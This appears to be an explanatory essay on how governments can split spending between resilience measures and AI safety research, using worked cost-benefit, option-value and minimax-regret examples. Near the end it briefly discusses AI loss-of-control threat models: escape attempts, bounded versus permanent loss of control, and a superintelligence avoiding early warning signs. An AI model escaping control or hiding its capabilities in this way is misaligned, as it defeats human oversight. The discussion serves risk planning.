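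Suppose attacks have a 50% chance of ending after five years and otherwise never end, and that a research programme and the backup system cost $100m each. The table shows the average gain after subtracting the cost, depending on how much the programme raises that 50% chance.

| What the government buys | Programme adds 10 points | Programme adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Backups only | $22m | $22m |
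| Research only | $43m | $187m |
| Both | $50m | $178m |

If the programme adds 10 points, the government should buy both the programme and the backups. If it adds 20 points, the government should leave out the backups, because the chance of endless danger falls to 30%, below the break-even point. A planner who chose each purchase separately would miss the programme's effect on whether the backups are worth buying.

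However, resilience can also help society keep trying to end the danger. After a bad attack, a government might move the programme's money and staff to repairs and never restart it. Suppose half of all attacks would end the programme without backups, but only a tenth would with them. If the programme needs five years and would add 10 points, it is worth about $127m without backups and $125m with them, so the two effects almost cancel.

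This second effect grows with the size of the failures. Losing some hospital records would seldom stop a research programme, but an attack that cut off power to laboratories for months might. There is therefore a stronger case for funding resilience that protects researchers, their equipment and public support for their work when a lasting solution is still some years away.

*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* compares the two kinds of spending under uncertainty. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues were 50% to 88% confident that about $40m would do more good if spent on preparing for a catastrophe that disables electricity and industry than on safety research for AI as capable as people. Yet they judged AI safety more important overall and thought it deserved more money in total. Like their study of resilient foods, the paper predates today's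 AI systems, but it still illustrates that the best use of the next $40m can differ from the best use of most of the budget, especially when one of the two areas has received very little.

### Waiting to find out

A government that doesn't know how long the danger will last could wait to buy backups until it knows more. Suppose it will learn in two years whether attacks will stop in year five or continue forever. If they will continue, it can buy the backups then, and if not, it can usually save the money.

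If there is a 50% chance that the danger will never end, buying now gains $22m on average and waiting gains $47m, even though waiting leaves the hospitals without backups for two years. Economists call the advantage of waiting "option value", because it comes from keeping a choice open until more is known. In this example, buying now is better only if the planner is more than about 91% sure that the danger will never end.

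The advantage disappears when attacks are more frequent:

| Hazard rate | Chance of an attack during the wait | Gain from buying now | Gain from waiting two years, then deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 10% | $22m | $47m |
| 10% a year | 18% | $144m | $141m |
| 20% a year | 33% | $388m | $335m |

Waiting also assumes that the government will have an answer in two years. If it has learned nothing new by then, it will have left the hospitals unprotected and will face the same decision.

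Waiting to learn whether the danger will end costs far more when a failure would kill everyone, because the failure could happen first. Suppose that extinction has a 0.5% chance each year and that a safety measure would cut this by a fifth. Postponing the measure for two years adds about 0.2 percentage points to each person's chance of dying. At the value of life in Jones's model, that is equivalent to losing $20,000 per person, or about $1tn in a country of 50 million. Few safety measures are expensive enough to justify waiting.

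Jones doesn't claim to know the right amount to spend on safety, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school. But a planner can be confident that the amount is large without knowing the exact figure.

A government can also pay for preparation without committing to the whole purchase. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* holds that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Suppose the government pays for design work and signs contracts today, so that if it decides in two years to build the backup system, it can finish in one year instead of three. If there is a 50% chance that the danger never ends, that head start is worth only about $5m, because the attacks are spread evenly over time and a late system still prevents most of the damage. Against a single crisis, such as Gan's 18-month sprint, a head start could be worth the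 whole value of the defence.

### Averages and regrets

All the calculations so far compare averages, so the answer changes with the planner's estimate of how likely the danger is to end. Planners who don't trust any such estimate can choose by regret instead. Regret is how much less a choice achieved than the best choice would have, given how things turned out. The cautious rule is to choose the division of the budget whose largest possible regret is smallest.

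The next table applies this rule to the $100m backup system. It assumes that the government can buy part of the system and get the same share of its benefits.

| Choice | Gain if danger ends after 5 years | Gain if it never ends | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the whole system now | −$56m | $100m | $56m |
| Buy 64% of it now | −$36m | $64m | $36m |
| Wait two years, then decide | zero | $94m | $6m |
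| Never buy | zero | zero | $100m |

Waiting is clearly best if the answer will arrive in two years. If it won't, minimising regret favours buying 64% of the system. Maximising expected value never leads to a partial purchase in this example, because a system worth more than its price should be bought whole and one worth less shouldn't be bought at all. At a 30% chance of endless danger, a planner who maximises expected value would buy nothing, while one who minimises regret would spend $64m.

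Minimising regret has serious weaknesses. It ignores probabilities, so a planner who was 99% sure that the danger would end in five years would still buy 64% of the system, losing about $35m on average. It also depends on which outcomes the planner lists. If the list includes extinction, the regret from failing to prevent it is so large that it determines the whole budget, however unlikely extinction is. The rule seems most useful for survivable failures when the planner has no good basis for a probability but can name the realistic outcomes. It is hard to defend when there is evidence about the probabilities.

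Gan uses a similar approach to another unknown, how productive safety research is. His regulator must set limits on monthly danger and on delay before finding out, so the limits have to hold at every level of productivity that the regulator can't rule out. One plan that does this puts all of a company's computing power into safety research at first, then follows the original development schedule after a delay. This is feasible partly because computing power quadruples every year in his scenario. A company that starts a year late can keep up the original pace of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety.

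At the lowest research productivity for which this plan still keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as in Gan's main scenario, customers would lose only 4.1% under the cheapest plan of this kind. Better evidence is therefore worth about nine percentage points of the value of those services. The figures are only illustrative, but they give a reason to spend money on measuring whether safety research works, in addition to doing more of it.

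### RAND's cost-benefit test

*Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (RAND, October 2025), by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, provides the most direct published method for this kind of problem. Jackson and Frelinger ask what would have to be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. With this method, a planner doesn't need to predict how often AI disasters will happen, only to judge whether they could believably happen often enough to justify the spending.

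Jackson and Frelinger based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson points out that even the largest scenario would fall well short of a national catastrophe. One incident he cites is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers in 2024. Staff had to repair the machines by hand, and US firms lost more than $5bn.

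Suppose a national programme costs $100m a year and would cut the damage an incident does to US firms by a fifth, from $5bn to $4bn. It breaks even if such incidents happen once every ten years. A prevention programme at the same price that stopped one incident in five would have the same break-even point. As with other recurring spending, that point doesn't depend on how long the danger lasts.

The test is less helpful for the worst failures. Against a $1tn disaster, the same programme would cover its cost if the disaster happened once in 2,000 years. Almost any programme can pass when the damage is that large, so a planner has to ask whether it would really remove a fifth of the damage. The planner could instead calculate how much of the damage the programme must remove to break even. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the programme needs to remove only 1% of the damage,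 but somebody still has to show that it does.

### Measures that pay either way

A measure is worth funding under either duration if its benefits over the shorter period cover its cost. The backup system passes this test if it costs less than $44m, or less than $17m if it takes three years to build. Cheap and quick measures therefore tend to pass, as do recurring ones such as the team that watches hospital networks, which returns $2 per dollar spent for as long as the danger lasts.

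An expensive, lasting measure can also pass if it helps with other problems. Hospitals will keep losing data to fires, staff mistakes and faulty updates whatever happens with AI. If the $100m backup system saved another $2.8m a year on these ordinary failures, about a quarter of what it saves on AI attacks, it would pay for itself even if those attacks stopped after five years.

RAND's researchers call such purchases "no regret" investments because society benefits from them whether or not a new risk appears. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* sets a similar standard for government preparations to slow AI development. Among other criteria, measures should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. They should also target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without slowing the spread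 of existing AI.

These standards address whether the danger will arrive, not how long it will last. A large stockpile of protection against one particular AI-designed virus is useless if that virus never appears and may be outdated if it appears late. Air filters in schools are useful in both cases because they also help protect children from colds.

Maharaj (2025), in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, favours measures that work at several scales, reinforce themselves and carry little risk of their own. These include off-switches, warning systems, plans for quarantining faulty AI, and ways for people to contact one another without AI. Many could be cheap enough to justify even if the danger is short. A hospital could print a telephone list and agree on a meeting place in an afternoon. Her proposal to decentralise the management of resources probably makes more sense against a long danger,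 because rebuilding a power grid or food supply around local control could be costly and take many years.

Cheap measures that are worthwhile whether or not the danger ends should come first, but they won't use up a large budget. To divide the rest, planners still have to judge how likely the danger is to end.

### What should change the split

Planners can revise that judgement as evidence arrives, and those who are nearly undecided should pay the most for evidence. An immediate and certain answer about duration would be worth about $36m to a government deciding on the $100m system if it put the chance that the danger would never end close to the 36% break-even point. The answer would be worth only about $5.6m to a government that was already 90% sure the danger would never end. That government would buy the system anyway, so the answer would help only in the 10% of cases where attacks were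 going to stop, by sparing it the $56m loss.

Three kinds of observation would be especially useful:

- **Repeated survivable attacks** are evidence of a higher hazard rate. Suppose a planner thinks that 2% and 10% a year are equally likely, and then watches for five years. The table shows how the results should change the planner's estimate, and how sure of endless danger the planner would then need to be to buy the backups.

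| Attacks in five years | Estimated hazard rate | Break-even chance of endless danger |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 6% | 25% |
| None | 5.2% | 33% |
| One | 8.2% | 11% |
| Two | 9.5% | 5% |

- **A longer adaptation buffer** makes defences that need frequent updates more worthwhile. Take the earlier example of a software defence that saves $10m a year when up to date, where a new attack method spreads every year and defenders need nine months to respond. If upkeep costs $6m a year, the defence pays for itself only if the buffer is longer than about four months. Current estimates of the buffer run from 3 to 12 months, so better measurements for particular skills, such as hacking, could settle whether to buy it.

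- **A verified safety method** makes an end to the danger more likely. If it lowered a planner's estimate of the chance of endless attacks from 50% to 30%, the $100m backup system would no longer be worth buying. But the method would have to work on models stronger than those its designers tested. It would also do nothing about dangerous models that people had already downloaded, so the planner's estimate for misuse should fall by less than the estimate for loss of control.

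Planners also have to decide which incidents count as evidence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates "deviation", which causes too little economic damage to count as a national event, from "bounded" loss of control, which causes great harm but which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and from permanent loss of control. A run of deviations is weak evidence that society can handle worse incidents, but a bounded incident that people contained is much better evidence that preparations for response work.

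Contained incidents may reveal little about a superintelligence. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that clear AI disasters probably won't involve a superintelligence, because a system able to kill everybody wouldn't make clumsy mistakes first. People may also get used to slightly more competent escape attempts without being alarmed by any one of them. If this is right, repeated survivable attacks are a good reason to spend more on hospital backups but a poor guide to how much to spend on research into controlling superintelligence. Waiting for a clear warning before funding that research would then be a mistake.

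Collecting this evidence costs money too. The Washington policy institute CNAS (2025) recommends working with other countries, including adversaries, on good practice for responding to AI incidents in real time. Planners could also use these contacts to learn sooner whether an attack was an isolated case.

A fall in the number of attacks may not mean the danger is over. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts*, cautions that terrorism is a dynamic risk because terrorists respond to defences. The same may be true of criminals who use AI. If attacks on hospitals stop a year after the hospitals install better defences, the attackers may have given up, or they may have moved on to water companies. If planners then cut spending on hospital defences, they could bring the attackers back.
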